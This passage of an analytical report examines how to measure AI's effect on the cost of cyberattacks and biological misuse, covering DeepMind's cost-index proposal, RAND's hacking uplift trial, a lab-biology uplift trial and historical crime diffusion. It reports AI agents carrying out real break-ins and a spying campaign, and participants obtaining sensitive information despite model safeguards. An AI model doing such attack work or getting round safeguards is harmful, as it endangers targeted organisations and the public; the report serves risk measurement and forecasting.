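*Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) summarises a separate investigation by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 found what was probably a spying operation that used a modified version of the same program. In August and September 2026, the attackers ran 25 operations, lasting from 20 minutes to more than 50 hours, against at least 19 organisations. They gained access to or took data from 10 of these organisations, or about half, compared with roughly a tenth in NorForge's estimate.

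Unit 42 did not estimate what this cost. Thirteen of the operations ran on GLM-5.2 and the others on two DeepSeek models. The attackers seem to have kept the stronger DeepSeek model for targets that the weaker one had failed to breach. A test that measures the cost of only one model will tend to overestimate the cost for attackers who save money this way.

One task also came with information about the target, including passwords, that a person must have gathered beforehand. This preparation may partly explain the higher success rate, and model fees would not include its cost.

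The investigators differ on how sophisticated the agents were. Snorre told Reuters that some of the solutions he saw were beyond a beginner. Unit 42 concluded that AI had made attacks more numerous and widened the range of targets, but had not made the attacks more complex, since the flaws were of familiar kinds and ordinary precautions still worked. Both may be right, because an agent can find a clever route into one company and get into most of the others through basic mistakes. In Unit 42's cases, AI mainly saved labour. One operator or a small team attacked 19 organisations within two weeks. Previously, operators' working hours would have limited how many they could attempt.

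## How could many attack costs be combined into one index?

A price index combines many prices into one number that shows how their general level has changed. To measure inflation, statisticians track the total cost of a basket of goods and services that households typically buy. In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed doing something similar for cyberattacks. Their paper, *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, describes a "basket of cyber goods", a set of typical attacks whose costs researchers would re-estimate as AI models improve.

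An index could help a company make a single decision about a model, such as whether to release it. The model may cut the cost of phishing by 90% but the cost of a complex break-in by only 10%, and someone has to decide how much each change matters.

### How the proposal works

The proposal has four steps:

1. Choose representative attack chains. The researchers drew on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks that Google's Threat Intelligence Group had recorded, as well as expert advice and public records of incidents. They looked for attacks that are common, do serious damage and seem likely to benefit from AI. They settled on seven general types, including phishing, malicious software and attacks through undisclosed flaws.
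2. Find the bottlenecks. For each stage of an attack, researchers consider how much time, effort and knowledge it takes, and how hard it is to repeat against more targets.
3. Test models on the bottlenecks. The tests should measure how much faster the work goes than without AI, how often it succeeds, how much expertise the user still needs and how easily the model can repeat the task.
4. Combine the results into a "cost differential score". A higher score means that the model makes attacks cheaper. The score might give more weight to attacks that are common or critical, but the researchers leave that choice open.

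### What thirteen famous attacks would cost

To find out which stages cost the most, the researchers surveyed ten Google experts in attacking computer systems. They chose thirteen attacks since 2010 that did, or could have done, exceptional harm. These included WannaCry, the Equifax breach and SolarWinds, a spying operation that reached its victims through a software supplier's updates.

Each expert took two attacks and estimated what every stage would require from a typical security expert at Google working without AI. The experts gave ranges for days of work and for direct expenses such as hardware. Seven attacks had two estimates, and six had one estimate that a second expert reviewed. The researchers converted the days of work into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year, and defined a bottleneck as any stage that accounted for at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

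| Stage | What the attacker does | Bottleneck in | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researches the target | 7 attacks | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Weaponisation | Prepares the tools | 9 attacks | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Delivery | Gets the tools to the target | 4 attacks | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Exploitation | Uses a weakness to gain entry | 4 attacks | 9.8% | $19,300 |
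| Installation | Secures lasting access | 2 attacks | 3.2% | $8,300 |
| Command and control | Directs the hacked machines remotely | 3 attacks | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, spies or destroys | 5 attacks | 17.6% | $525,000 |

At 250 working days a year, the $206,700 for weaponisation represents about 103 days of one expert's work.

The average shares add up to about 100%, so they must cover all thirteen attacks, not just those where a stage was a bottleneck. Weaponisation made up less than 10% of the cost in four attacks, so it must have averaged about half of the cost in the other nine to bring the overall average to 36%.

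SolarWinds distorts the last row. Without it, the average cost of acting on objectives drops from $525,000 to $16,500, and its average share from 17.6% to 11%. If the dollar averages also cover all thirteen attacks, this stage of SolarWinds cost about $6.6 million, or 13 years of a Google expert's work.

### How much one cheaper stage saves

The shares make it possible to calculate how far the cost of a whole attack falls when AI makes some of its stages cheaper. For each stage, multiply its share by the fraction of its cost that remains, then add up the results:

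new cost ÷ old cost = sum of (share × fraction remaining)

Suppose AI cuts the cost of weaponisation by 90% and changes nothing else. Using the average share of 36%, the result is

0.36 × 0.10 + 0.64 × 1 = 0.676

The total falls by only about 32%. Even if weaponisation became free, it would fall by only 36%.

A 90% fall in the total would require savings at almost every stage. AI could make every stage 90% cheaper. If it made only weaponisation free, the other stages would still have to become 84% cheaper. Alternatively, it could make the five most expensive stages free, leaving only the costs of installation and command and control. If even one bottleneck stayed as expensive as before, the total could not fall by more than 90%, because a bottleneck is defined as making up at least a tenth of the cost.

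The average also hides large differences between attacks. Making weaponisation 90% cheaper would save an average of about 45% of the total cost in the nine attacks where it was a bottleneck, but less than 9% in each of the other four.

Adding up dollars instead of averaging percentages gives a different result. The average costs in the table total about $837,000, and weaponisation makes up a quarter of that, so a 90% saving on weaponisation would lower the total by 22%. SolarWinds dominates the dollar total but counts as only one of thirteen attacks when researchers average the percentages.

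All these figures leave out the work of turning an attack into money. Golden Gate Institute's *Attack Chain Analyses* criticises the DeepMind framework for omitting money laundering and similar tasks. If laundering cost as much as the seven stages combined, weaponisation's share would halve to 18%, and making weaponisation 90% cheaper would cut the total cost by only 16%.

The institute also looks for bottlenecks by asking which steps get harder the more often attackers repeat them. For example, some denial-of-service attacks flood a target with traffic from hacked machines. The institute expects AI to increase these attacks only slightly, because attackers may run out of easily hacked machines and of profitable, unprotected targets. A cost index could fall steeply while these shortages kept the number of attacks almost unchanged.

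### What Google has published so far

The researchers tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 new challenges. It solved 12, including four of the 28 medium challenges but none of the 12 hard ones. The published results include solve rates and a heat map of the stages that AI might make cheaper, but no dollar index.

To build a cost index from solve rates, an analyst would also need to know how long people take on the same challenges and how much the model's attempts cost. Fees like those in the previous section could be used to estimate the model's costs. Some attack stages also lack good tests. The researchers argue that existing tests concentrate on exploiting flaws and neglect tasks such as avoiding detection. An index that assumed no savings for untested stages would understate the fall in cost.

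Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) offers a way to fill part of this gap. Experts estimated what each stage of more than ten major attacks had cost, and how much of that stage AI could foreseeably automate. Multiplying each stage's share of the total cost by the fraction AI could automate, then adding the results, would give a rough estimate of the share of the attack's cost that AI could save, before subtracting AI fees.

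However, the report still gives the model's own results as challenges solved. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, up from six for the Gemini 2.5 models. It completed none of 13 new challenges that simulate whole attacks. Google made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. A challenge that the model always solves therefore counts the same as one that it solves once in 200 attempts, even though, if each attempt cost $5, a success would cost $5 on the first and $1,000 on the second.

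Google still builds its assessments around a threshold. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes cyber threat models and assesses whether the model has reached a critical level of capability.

### Which attacks should count most?

Once researchers have a cost for each attack, they need to decide how much weight to give it. Suppose the basket contains three kinds of attack, with invented figures:

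| Attack | Cost in year 1 | Cost in year 2 | Number in year 1 | Number in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | $10 | $1 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Ordinary break-in | $100 | $80 | 100 | 50 |
| Attack through an undisclosed flaw | $10,000 | $9,000 | 1 | 1 |

In the first year, attackers spend $10,000 on each kind, or $30,000 in total. The same attacks would cost $18,000 at the second year's prices, so an index with fixed weights (a Laspeyres index) falls by 40%.

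A Paasche index uses updated weights, here the second year's attacks. Those attacks cost $23,000 and would have cost $115,000 a year earlier, so the index falls by 80%.

Both calculations are correct. The updated index falls further because phishing, which got much cheaper, makes up a far larger share of attacks in the second year than in the first. Economists sometimes compromise by multiplying the two indices and taking the square root, which gives a fall of 65% here.

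Fixed weights are probably better for warning of future harm. Updated weights depend on this year's attack counts, which are unreliable and arrive late. Updated weights also build the increase in attacks into the index that is meant to predict it.

Even fixed weights have to be based on something. DeepMind's researchers suggest using how common or how critical each attack is, and these can give very different results. In the example, weighting the percentage changes by the number of attacks in the first year gives a fall of 84%, because nearly all the attacks are phishing. If each phishing attack does $100 of damage, each ordinary break-in $5,000 and each attack through an undisclosed flaw $5 million, weighting by damage gives a fall of only 12%.

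The researcher's choice of weights can change the index more than a new AI model does. Publishing the cost of each attack alongside the index would at least let readers apply their own weights.

### Switching to cheaper methods

When beef gets more expensive, many people buy chicken, so the cost of feeding a household rises less than the price of beef. Attackers can often switch methods too.

Suppose it costs $1,000 to get into a company's network through an undisclosed flaw and $400 with a stolen password. AI then lowers the cost of the first method to $300. If the basket contains attacks through undisclosed flaws, the cost of that item falls by 70%. But an attacker who only wants to get in would have used a stolen password before, so their cost falls from $400 to $300, or by 25%.

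An index could avoid this problem by listing goals instead of methods and pricing each goal at the cost of its cheapest method. It would need separate entries for attackers with fewer options. A spy whose target does not use passwords, for example, really does save 70%.

### Better attacks and harder targets

Price statisticians try to adjust for changes in quality. If a new phone costs the same as last year's but has a better camera, they may record a fall in price. For attacks, using cost per success makes part of this adjustment, because it accounts for how often a method works. Researchers also have to keep the definition of success the same, so that access to a minor website does not count as much as access to a payment system.

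The targets also change. Suppose that breaking into a test system from 2024 cost $500 that year and costs $50 now, but breaking into an up-to-date system costs $400. The cost has fallen by 90% for the old system and by 20% for the systems that careful companies use today. The 90% drop reflects only progress in AI, while the 20% drop also reflects progress in defence. Organisations that never update their software may face a drop closer to 90%.

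An index can also miss improvements in linking the stages of an attack. Anthropic gave its maximum risk score to an AI-run spying campaign that it disrupted in November 2025. The campaign was unusual because the software around the AI model linked the stages with little human help, not because of the number of techniques it used. An index that priced each technique separately would miss most of the saving from that software. To measure it, researchers would have to test whole attack chains and count the hours that people spend supervising them.

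### Attacks that did not exist before

An attack that nobody carried out in the base year has no price for that year, and it gets no weight in an index based on that year's spending, however cheap it later becomes.

One solution is to estimate the lowest price at which nobody would have bought the attack. For attackers who want money, that is roughly what the attack brings in. For example, an extortion scheme tailored to each victim might bring in $50 per victim on average but have cost $500 in human labour. If AI cuts the cost to $20, that is a 96% fall from $500 but a 60% fall from the break-even value of $50. The 60% figure better reflects what attackers have gained, because nobody was paying $500.

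The DeepMind proposal allows for new attacks by including anticipated ones in the basket and revising the basket over time. Experts would have to guess an attack's weight before it happens, and might not think of the attack at all.

Tests go out of date too. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that the industry was already redesigning how it measures models' cyber abilities. When a new version of a product replaces an old one, statisticians can price both for a while and join the two series. Joining them is difficult if a new test is much harder than the old one. Gemini 3 Pro solved almost all of Google's old hard challenges and none of the new ones, so there was no finite AI cost for the new challenges to join to the old series.

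One way around this is to count human experts among the available methods, as Erol and colleagues do. A new challenge would then enter the index at the cost of human labour, and that cost would fall only when a model could do the work for less.

### Criminals do not earn Google salaries

A salary of $500,000 a year is about $250 an hour, or 46 times the average Russian wage in the first section. If an attack consists entirely of labour at one wage, the wage does not affect the cost shares. Weaponisation makes up 36% of the cost whether the worker earns $250 an hour or $5.

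The wage researchers assume affects how much money AI appears to save attackers. Suppose that a stage takes ten days of work and a model can do it for $200. AI saves 99% if the work is valued at the Google salary ($20,000), but only 54% at the Russian wage (about $440). Valuing attackers' time at Google's rate could therefore make AI look much more disruptive than it is.

The researchers chose one standard worker to make the thirteen attacks comparable, and asked the experts for the least that a sophisticated attacker would need. A typical criminal probably works more slowly than a Google expert, which would offset some of the difference in pay. The survey recorded days of work and direct expenses separately, so the researchers could recalculate the costs with several wages and working speeds. If the index fell by a similar amount each time, the choice of salary would matter little.

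### Famous attacks are unusual

The thirteen attacks in the survey are a poor guide to everyday cybercrime. Many involved skilled teams, and some had government backing. Ordinary criminals often reuse or buy tools, so weaponisation may be a much smaller part of their costs. The experts also estimated what it would take to repeat successful attacks, so their estimates may leave out the cost of failed attempts.

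This choice makes more sense if the purpose is to warn of rare disasters, as it is in Google's safety framework. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly advises AI companies to write detailed scenarios that specify the attacker, the techniques and the estimated impact. Fraud against individuals would need a separate basket.

The broader set of seven attack types has a different bias, because the researchers favoured attacks that seemed likely to benefit from AI. It probably overstates the average fall in attack costs, just as an inflation index would overstate inflation if it included only goods whose prices experts expected to rise. The set could still give an early warning, since the first large savings should appear where AI helps most.

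### Can skill be added to money?

The framework lists knowledge as a separate kind of cost, but the survey expresses every cost as the time and expenses of someone who already has the knowledge. This can hide changes in how hard the knowledge is to acquire, which matter most.

Suppose an attack takes an expert 100 days. One AI model cuts this to 50 days of expert work. Another cuts it to 50 days of work that a beginner can do. Both models save 50 days, but if experts earn $2,000 a day and beginners $200, the first lowers the cost from $200,000 to $100,000 and the second lowers it to $10,000.

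Wages therefore capture some of the value of skill, but only for attackers who can hire skilled people. For those who can't, the second model lowers the cost from infinity to $10,000, and an average that includes an infinite cost is meaningless.

Researchers could instead calculate separate indices for beginners, experienced criminals and expert teams, much as some countries publish separate inflation figures for pensioners. To estimate how much skill attackers still need, the framework suggests recording how complex the instructions and setup must be before the model succeeds. A more direct method is to give the same model to people with different levels of experience and see who can finish the task.

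## What can uplift studies say about future misuse?

An uplift study measures how much AI helps people do a task by comparing participants who have access to it with participants who don't. Two large trials that began in 2025, one in hacking and one in laboratory biology, found little uplift. The hacking results were out of date when they appeared, because AI agents could by then complete the same challenges almost on their own.

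### How an uplift study works

Researchers assign volunteers to the two groups at random so that the groups are likely to be about equally able at the start. Without random assignment, a difference in results is hard to interpret. IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a hacking competition in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. The top AI-assisted teams solved 27% of the challenges, compared with 16% for the top human-only teams, but skilled teams may have been more likely to use AI agents. Among lower-ranked teams, those with AI were 12.5% slower, which could also be due to either the AI or the people.

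The control group normally has ordinary internet access, because a would-be offender has it too. Without it, the measured benefit of AI would include anything a search engine could find. For the biology trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues blocked language models on the control group's devices and network, including the AI answers that search engines display. Participants could read discussion forums but not post questions, so they couldn't get help from an expert. Despite the block, four of the 76 people in the control group said afterwards that they had occasionally used AI.

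Volunteers can't commit real crimes, so they work on proxy tasks, such as breaking into practice systems or doing harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills. Researchers record how many volunteers finish, and often how far the others get and how long the work takes.

The results also depend on how well people use the AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI, draws on interviews with specialists. Many of them had seen participants use AI less than researchers expected, and most thought that studies of a model's maximum capability should use participants with AI training or experience. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training before assigning them to groups, so the training could not explain a difference between the groups.

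### RAND's hacking trial

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned RAND to test how much AI helps less skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on 157 participants, some novices and some with technical skills, who attempted hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of them had AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

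The challenges made up three complete attack chains. Differences in completion rates between people with and without AI were generally not statistically significant, so they could easily be due to chance. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants.

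Small groups can differ by 18 points through luck alone. Suppose, as an invented example, that each group had 40 novices and about half of them finished. The 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 22 points in either direction.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" and suggest that AI gave people some combination of basic skills and the motivation to carry on. If the same happens outside the laboratory, AI may lead more people to try hacking, even if few get far.

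Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though these differences were not significant either. The comparison leaves out everyone who failed. If AI enabled some slower people to finish, they would have lowered the AI group's average speed, so the speedup for an individual could be larger than these figures.

The models' safeguards also hindered participants. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those participants needed three or more further messages.

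### Agents solve the same challenges

RAND published the trial on May 28, 2026. Four weeks later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had solved all the same challenges running on two models from the 4.6 generation. Each challenge took less than an hour, and the fees for all of them came to less than $20. The human participants had been given eight hours and had almost never solved the harder challenges.

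The trial measured what people could do with the chatbots of August 2025, whereas the retest measured what an agent could do with newer models and little help, so the retest doesn't mean that the trial was wrong. Because both the model and the way of using it changed, the retest can't show how much each contributed. Some agents available in 2025 might already have solved challenges that people with chatbots could not.

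The retest also didn't include any novices. The researchers ran the agent themselves, using instructions that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and stepped in only when a process got stuck. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone able to install Claude Code could do the same. That is plausible, but a novice might not notice a stuck process or know how to fix it. The cost may also be slightly too low, because one model benefited from a different model's earlier progress on the same target.

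The agents' abilities dated from April 2026 at the latest, so the trial no longer described the best available AI when it came out in May. AISI tracks this progress by estimating the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long they take a human expert. *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (Help Net Security) reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months three months earlier. At the faster rate, task length would have doubled twice between August 2025 and the trial's publication, so the newest models could handle tasks about four times as long. Progress then outpaced that estimate. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten AISI's hardest hacking test by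 December 2026.

### The biology trial

Active Site, a non-profit that tests AI's effects on biology, ran the other large trial from June to August 2025. It recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their tasks represented parts of a process that someone could misuse, but the materials were harmless. The 77 people in the AI group could use all the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters switched off.

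The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) did, compared with five in the control group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

The secondary findings were more favourable to AI. The AI group had a higher success rate than the control group on four of the five tasks. The gap was largest on one core task, which 68.8% of the AI group completed, compared with 55.3% of the control group. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. When the researchers broke the work into 22 steps, they found that 21 of the steps were completed by a larger share of the AI group. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the success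 rate, to 2.6.

These findings suggest that AI helped people get started and make progress, much like the onboarding effect in RAND's trial. But they are weaker evidence than the main result. Hong and colleagues devised the combined analysis after seeing how few people finished, and a study that compares many outcomes will usually find some differences by chance.

### What the trial could have missed

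A study's statistical power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Hong and colleagues planned their trial assuming completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The tasks were much harder than expected, and with only nine completions in total, the trial had enough power to detect only a very large effect.

Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had a 36% chance of detecting it. For a rise to about 17%, or 11 percentage points, the chance was 73%. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. The gain needed to reach that level does not appear in the paper, but a standard approximation gives a rough estimate:

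detectable gain ≈ 2.49 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ n]

Here p₁ is the completion rate without AI, p₂ is the rate with AI and n is the number of people in each group. The 2.49 corresponds to 80% power and the type of test the researchers used. With a p₁ of 6.6% and 76 people per group, the smallest detectable p₂ is about 20%, a gain of about 13 percentage points. AI would therefore have had to triple the completion rate for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. To have the same chance of detecting a doubling, the trial would have needed about 500 participants in total.

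The trial was still informative to people who had expected a large effect. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and biology experts to predict the results. The median forecast was a 12% completion rate without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%. The trial would probably have detected a 15-point gain like the one in the median forecast.

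*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which draws on a pilot study, argues that uplift studies should aim to describe how AI changes the way people work, rather than aim for the statistical power to test whether uplift exists. A detailed description can help a developer decide which safeguards to build, but a forecaster also needs to know the size of the effect, which a description of a few people can't provide.

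### Better results at a computer

Similar models produced much more uplift in tasks that needed no laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours to answer difficult biology questions and solve problems on a computer. Novices with AI were 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also did better than experts without AI on three of the four tests that experts had taken. The study was small, with ten people on the written questions and 47 on the programming tasks, but the effect was large enough to be clear.

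The models in the two studies came from the same generation, so better models can't explain the difference. The results may differ because laboratory work depends on hands-on skill, which text cannot easily teach. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) later found another cause in the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI. In one task, the original study had counted 56 people in the AI group as making the right choices at the planning stage, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had gone on to use a plan that could have worked. The models' advice about the plan had often been wrong. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), not 21% (12 of 56).

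Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and respond better to badly worded questions. Repeating the trial might therefore show more uplift, even if hands-on skill is as hard to acquire as before.

### Turning a completion rate into a cost

Uplift studies usually report how much AI raises the completion rate for a task, not how much it lowers the cost. AI could halve the time a task takes without helping anyone new to finish it, so the cost would fall while the completion rate stayed the same. The same gain in completion can also mean a large or small reduction in cost, depending on how many people could already do the task.

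To illustrate the conversion with RAND's trial, suppose each attempt takes eight hours of work at the American wage of $34.55 an hour used earlier, so the labour for one attempt costs $276. Dividing that by the completion rate gives the labour cost per success. The table applies RAND's 18-point gain to three invented starting completion rates.

| Completion without AI | Completion with AI | Cost per success without AI | Cost per success with AI | Fall in cost |
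|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | $13,820 | $1,382 | 90% |
| 20% | 38% | $1,382 | $727 | 47% |
| 60% | 78% | $461 | $354 | 23% |

The same uplift could therefore mean that the cost fell by a quarter or by nine-tenths.

The price of the AI matters too, especially where wages are low. If each attempt in the middle row also used up a $20 subscription, the cost would fall by 44% at the American wage but only 23% at the Russian wage of $5.47.

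The same calculation can include speed. Suppose that people who succeed without AI take six hours, that AI makes them 2.2 times faster, and that everyone who fails uses all eight hours. In the middle row, AI then cuts the work per success by 58%, from 38 hours to about 16. Failed attempts account for more than four-fifths of those 16 hours, so making successful people even faster would save little time.

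Converting the biology trial's result to hours per completion mostly shows how uncertain the result was. If everyone used all 156 hours, the AI group spent about 3,000 hours per completion, over a quarter more than the control group's 2,400 or so. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the hours per completion by 62% or more than quadrupled them.

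Results near zero are also hard to convert into a cost per success. If none of 78 people completed a challenge, the true completion rate could still be nearly 4%. At eight hours per attempt, the cost per success could be as low as about $7,200, or infinite. RAND's retest removed most of this uncertainty for the harder chains, because the fees for solving all of the challenges were less than one participant's pay for eight hours, even at the Russian wage. As in other agent tests, those fees exclude the cost of supervision and of much of the work a real attack requires.

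An average cost per success makes most sense for a gang that can hire many novices and accept that some will fail. For people acting alone, AI in the middle row may have made the task possible for 18 more in every hundred without changing anything for the 62 who still can't do it.

### What trials leave out

Real attackers have more time than study participants do. RAND's volunteers had eight hours, while the AI agents in the break-ins of October 2026 typically took about 23 hours to succeed. Active Site's participants had eight weeks but were not allowed to study between sessions. A person who keeps trying for a year may learn what a novice could not learn in eight weeks, and AI might speed up that learning by more or less than it did in the trial.

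Volunteers also have different motives from criminals. Most of Active Site's participants were Boston-area undergraduates who received an hourly wage and a bonus for finishing the study. Twenty-five of the 153 left early or missed too many sessions. A criminal who expects a large reward may be more persistent, but many would-be criminals also lose interest quickly. Nobody knows which kind of criminal the volunteers resemble more.

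Proxy tasks leave out parts of the real job. The biology trial supplied the materials and equipment and did not require participants to combine the tasks into one process. RAND's challenges had no defenders who could notice an attack and respond. These omissions make the tasks easier, so completion rates may overstate real-world success. Measured uplift could be too high or too low, since AI might be especially useful, or useless, for the missing parts.

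Because models refuse some requests, a trial can produce different results for the same model depending on whether its safeguards are on. A trial with safeguards on measures what the product adds for an ordinary customer, while one with them off, like Active Site's, comes closer to measuring what an attacker could get from an open-weight model of the same ability. Safeguards may also change after a trial ends, and they vary in how much they obstruct people. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

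Uplift trials recruit their participants, so they can't measure how many people would attempt the act on their own. This is their most serious limitation for forecasting. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt an attack and 6% succeed, for a total of 60 successes. If AI doubles the success rate, there will be 120. If news that attacks have become easier also draws in 9,000 more people with the same 12% chance of success, there will be 1,200. A trial would measure only the doubled success rate, not the tenfold increase in attempts.

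A survey by Parry and colleagues suggests that forecasters take such gaps into account. The researchers asked them to imagine that a repeat of the biology trial found a fivefold uplift, with completion rising from 5% to 25%. Their median estimate of the chance that people would cause a large outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The forecasters evidently thought much of the risk depended on things other than uplift.

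### What trials can show that agent tests cannot

Tests of agents are faster and cheaper than trials with people, but they measure what a model can do alone. Many harmful acts still need a person, who may misunderstand good advice, trust bad advice or give up. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices who were using them, so a forecast based on the models' own scores would have overestimated what those novices could do.

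Trials also record how people's behaviour changes over time. Over the eight weeks of the biology trial, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Participants who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at the task the researchers examined, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work to a model. If people learn to use AI better, uplift could rise without any improvement in the models.

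Tests of biological knowledge are becoming less useful as warnings. When nearly every new model passes a test, a pass is little help in judging how the risk has changed. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many of the questions are no longer informative, though some hard ones still distinguish between models.

Repeated trials could show a trend. One of the biology trial's senior authors, writing for the evaluation group METR (2026), proposes running a trial about every six months and using the results to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, partly because the design was new. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model to a trial is relatively cheap. The proposal assumes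 that developers can tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial finds a problem, so it does not suit open-weight models.

The trials would probably have to be larger to reveal a gradual trend. After seeing the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' respondents predicted that 7% of an AI group would complete the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If they are right and the control group stays at 6.6%, a trial of the original size would have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting uplift even in 2030. Detecting a change in uplift between two trials is even harder, because both have a margin of error. Uplift would have to rise from zero to about 17 percentage points for the change to be detectable.

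The median forecasts may be too low, since respondents made them before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how much of the 2025 result came from mistakes that newer models avoid. Larger uplift would be easier to detect. Researchers could also learn more from each trial by recording the hours, AI fees and number of attempts for every participant, including those who fail. They could then calculate the cost per success directly.

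## Does misuse spread once it becomes cheap?

Denial-of-service attacks for hire, rented ransomware and sexual deepfakes were all cheap for years before they caused their most widespread harm, and in each case something besides the price had changed by then. The evidence on AI is more recent and more disputed. Researchers who read criminal forums up to July 2026 found that AI had changed hacking very little, while AI companies and security firms described a growing threat. Break-ins in autumn 2026 settled part of that disagreement.

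### Six stages in the growth of a crime

*Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) compares cybercriminals to technology founders. A new crime has to get started, grow and survive competition, and it can fail at any point. The last column of the table applies the paper's six-stage model to a fall in the cost of misuse.

| Stage | What it means | What cheaper AI could change |
|---|---|---|
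| Preconditions | The technology and the victims exist | Little, unless AI creates new targets, such as company chatbots |
| Barriers to entry | Beginners need skill, money or contacts | A lot, if skill or money was keeping people out |
| Paths to scale | Offenders find ways to grow beyond a few attempts | A lot, because one person can run more attacks |
| Bottlenecks | Something limits growth, such as moving stolen money | Only as much as AI can do of the slow part |
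| Weak defenders | Nobody is able or willing to stop the crime | Uncertain, because defenders get cheaper AI too |
| Saturation | Offenders run out of victims or compete away their profits | It may arrive sooner |

Under this model, a crime can get much cheaper without becoming more common. *Plug and Prey?*, a study of anonymous online markets, points out that outsourcing already lowers the barriers for aspiring criminals. If a beginner can rent a working tool for a few dollars, making that tool cheaper to produce will attract few new offenders. In a saturated market, a lower cost may only lead the same offenders to make more attempts and earn less from each.

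Criminals also tend to grow slowly because they have no investors. On Light Blue Touchpaper, the team says a gang has to pay for new tools out of its profits, like a start-up "with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". A fall in fixed costs may therefore matter more to criminals than to a legitimate company that could borrow the money.

### How long earlier crimes took to spread

| Crime | When it was already cheap | When the harm grew or peaked | Rough delay |
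|---|---|---|---|
| Denial-of-service attacks for hire | Probably by 2014 | Steady growth from early 2017 | At least two and a half years |
| Rented ransomware | About 2015 | Major attacks in 2021 | Six years |
| Sexual deepfakes | 2023 | Mass use in early 2026 | Under three years |

These delays depend heavily on what counts as cheap and what counts as widespread. All three crimes had victims from the start.

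Websites known as booters flood a victim's internet connection with traffic for a fee. Many of their customers are young gamers who want to knock an opponent offline. Collier, Thomas and colleagues put the typical price at $10 to $20 a month in *Booting the Booters* (2019). They counted attacks from mid-2014 onwards using decoy computers, which attackers unknowingly used to relay their traffic. In the United States and several European countries, the count stayed flat until the beginning of 2017 and then rose steadily. Using a statistical model, they estimated that attacks worldwide grew by about 1% a week between mid-2016 and early 2019, enough to double the number every 16 months.

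A fall in price does not seem to explain this growth. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) still gives a price of a few dollars a month, or around $20 for unlimited use. Most of the growth came from one technique that multiplies the traffic an attacker sends. In China, it caught on about six months later but mostly replaced an older technique, so the total hardly changed. Better measurement may also account for some of the rise. The decoys recorded nearly all of one large booter's attacks that used the new technique, but only a third of its attacks overall.

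The true delay could be longer than two and a half years, because booters existed before the data begin. But in 2014, one booter logged 285,414 attacks in less than six months. If that already counts as widespread harm, there was little or no delay.

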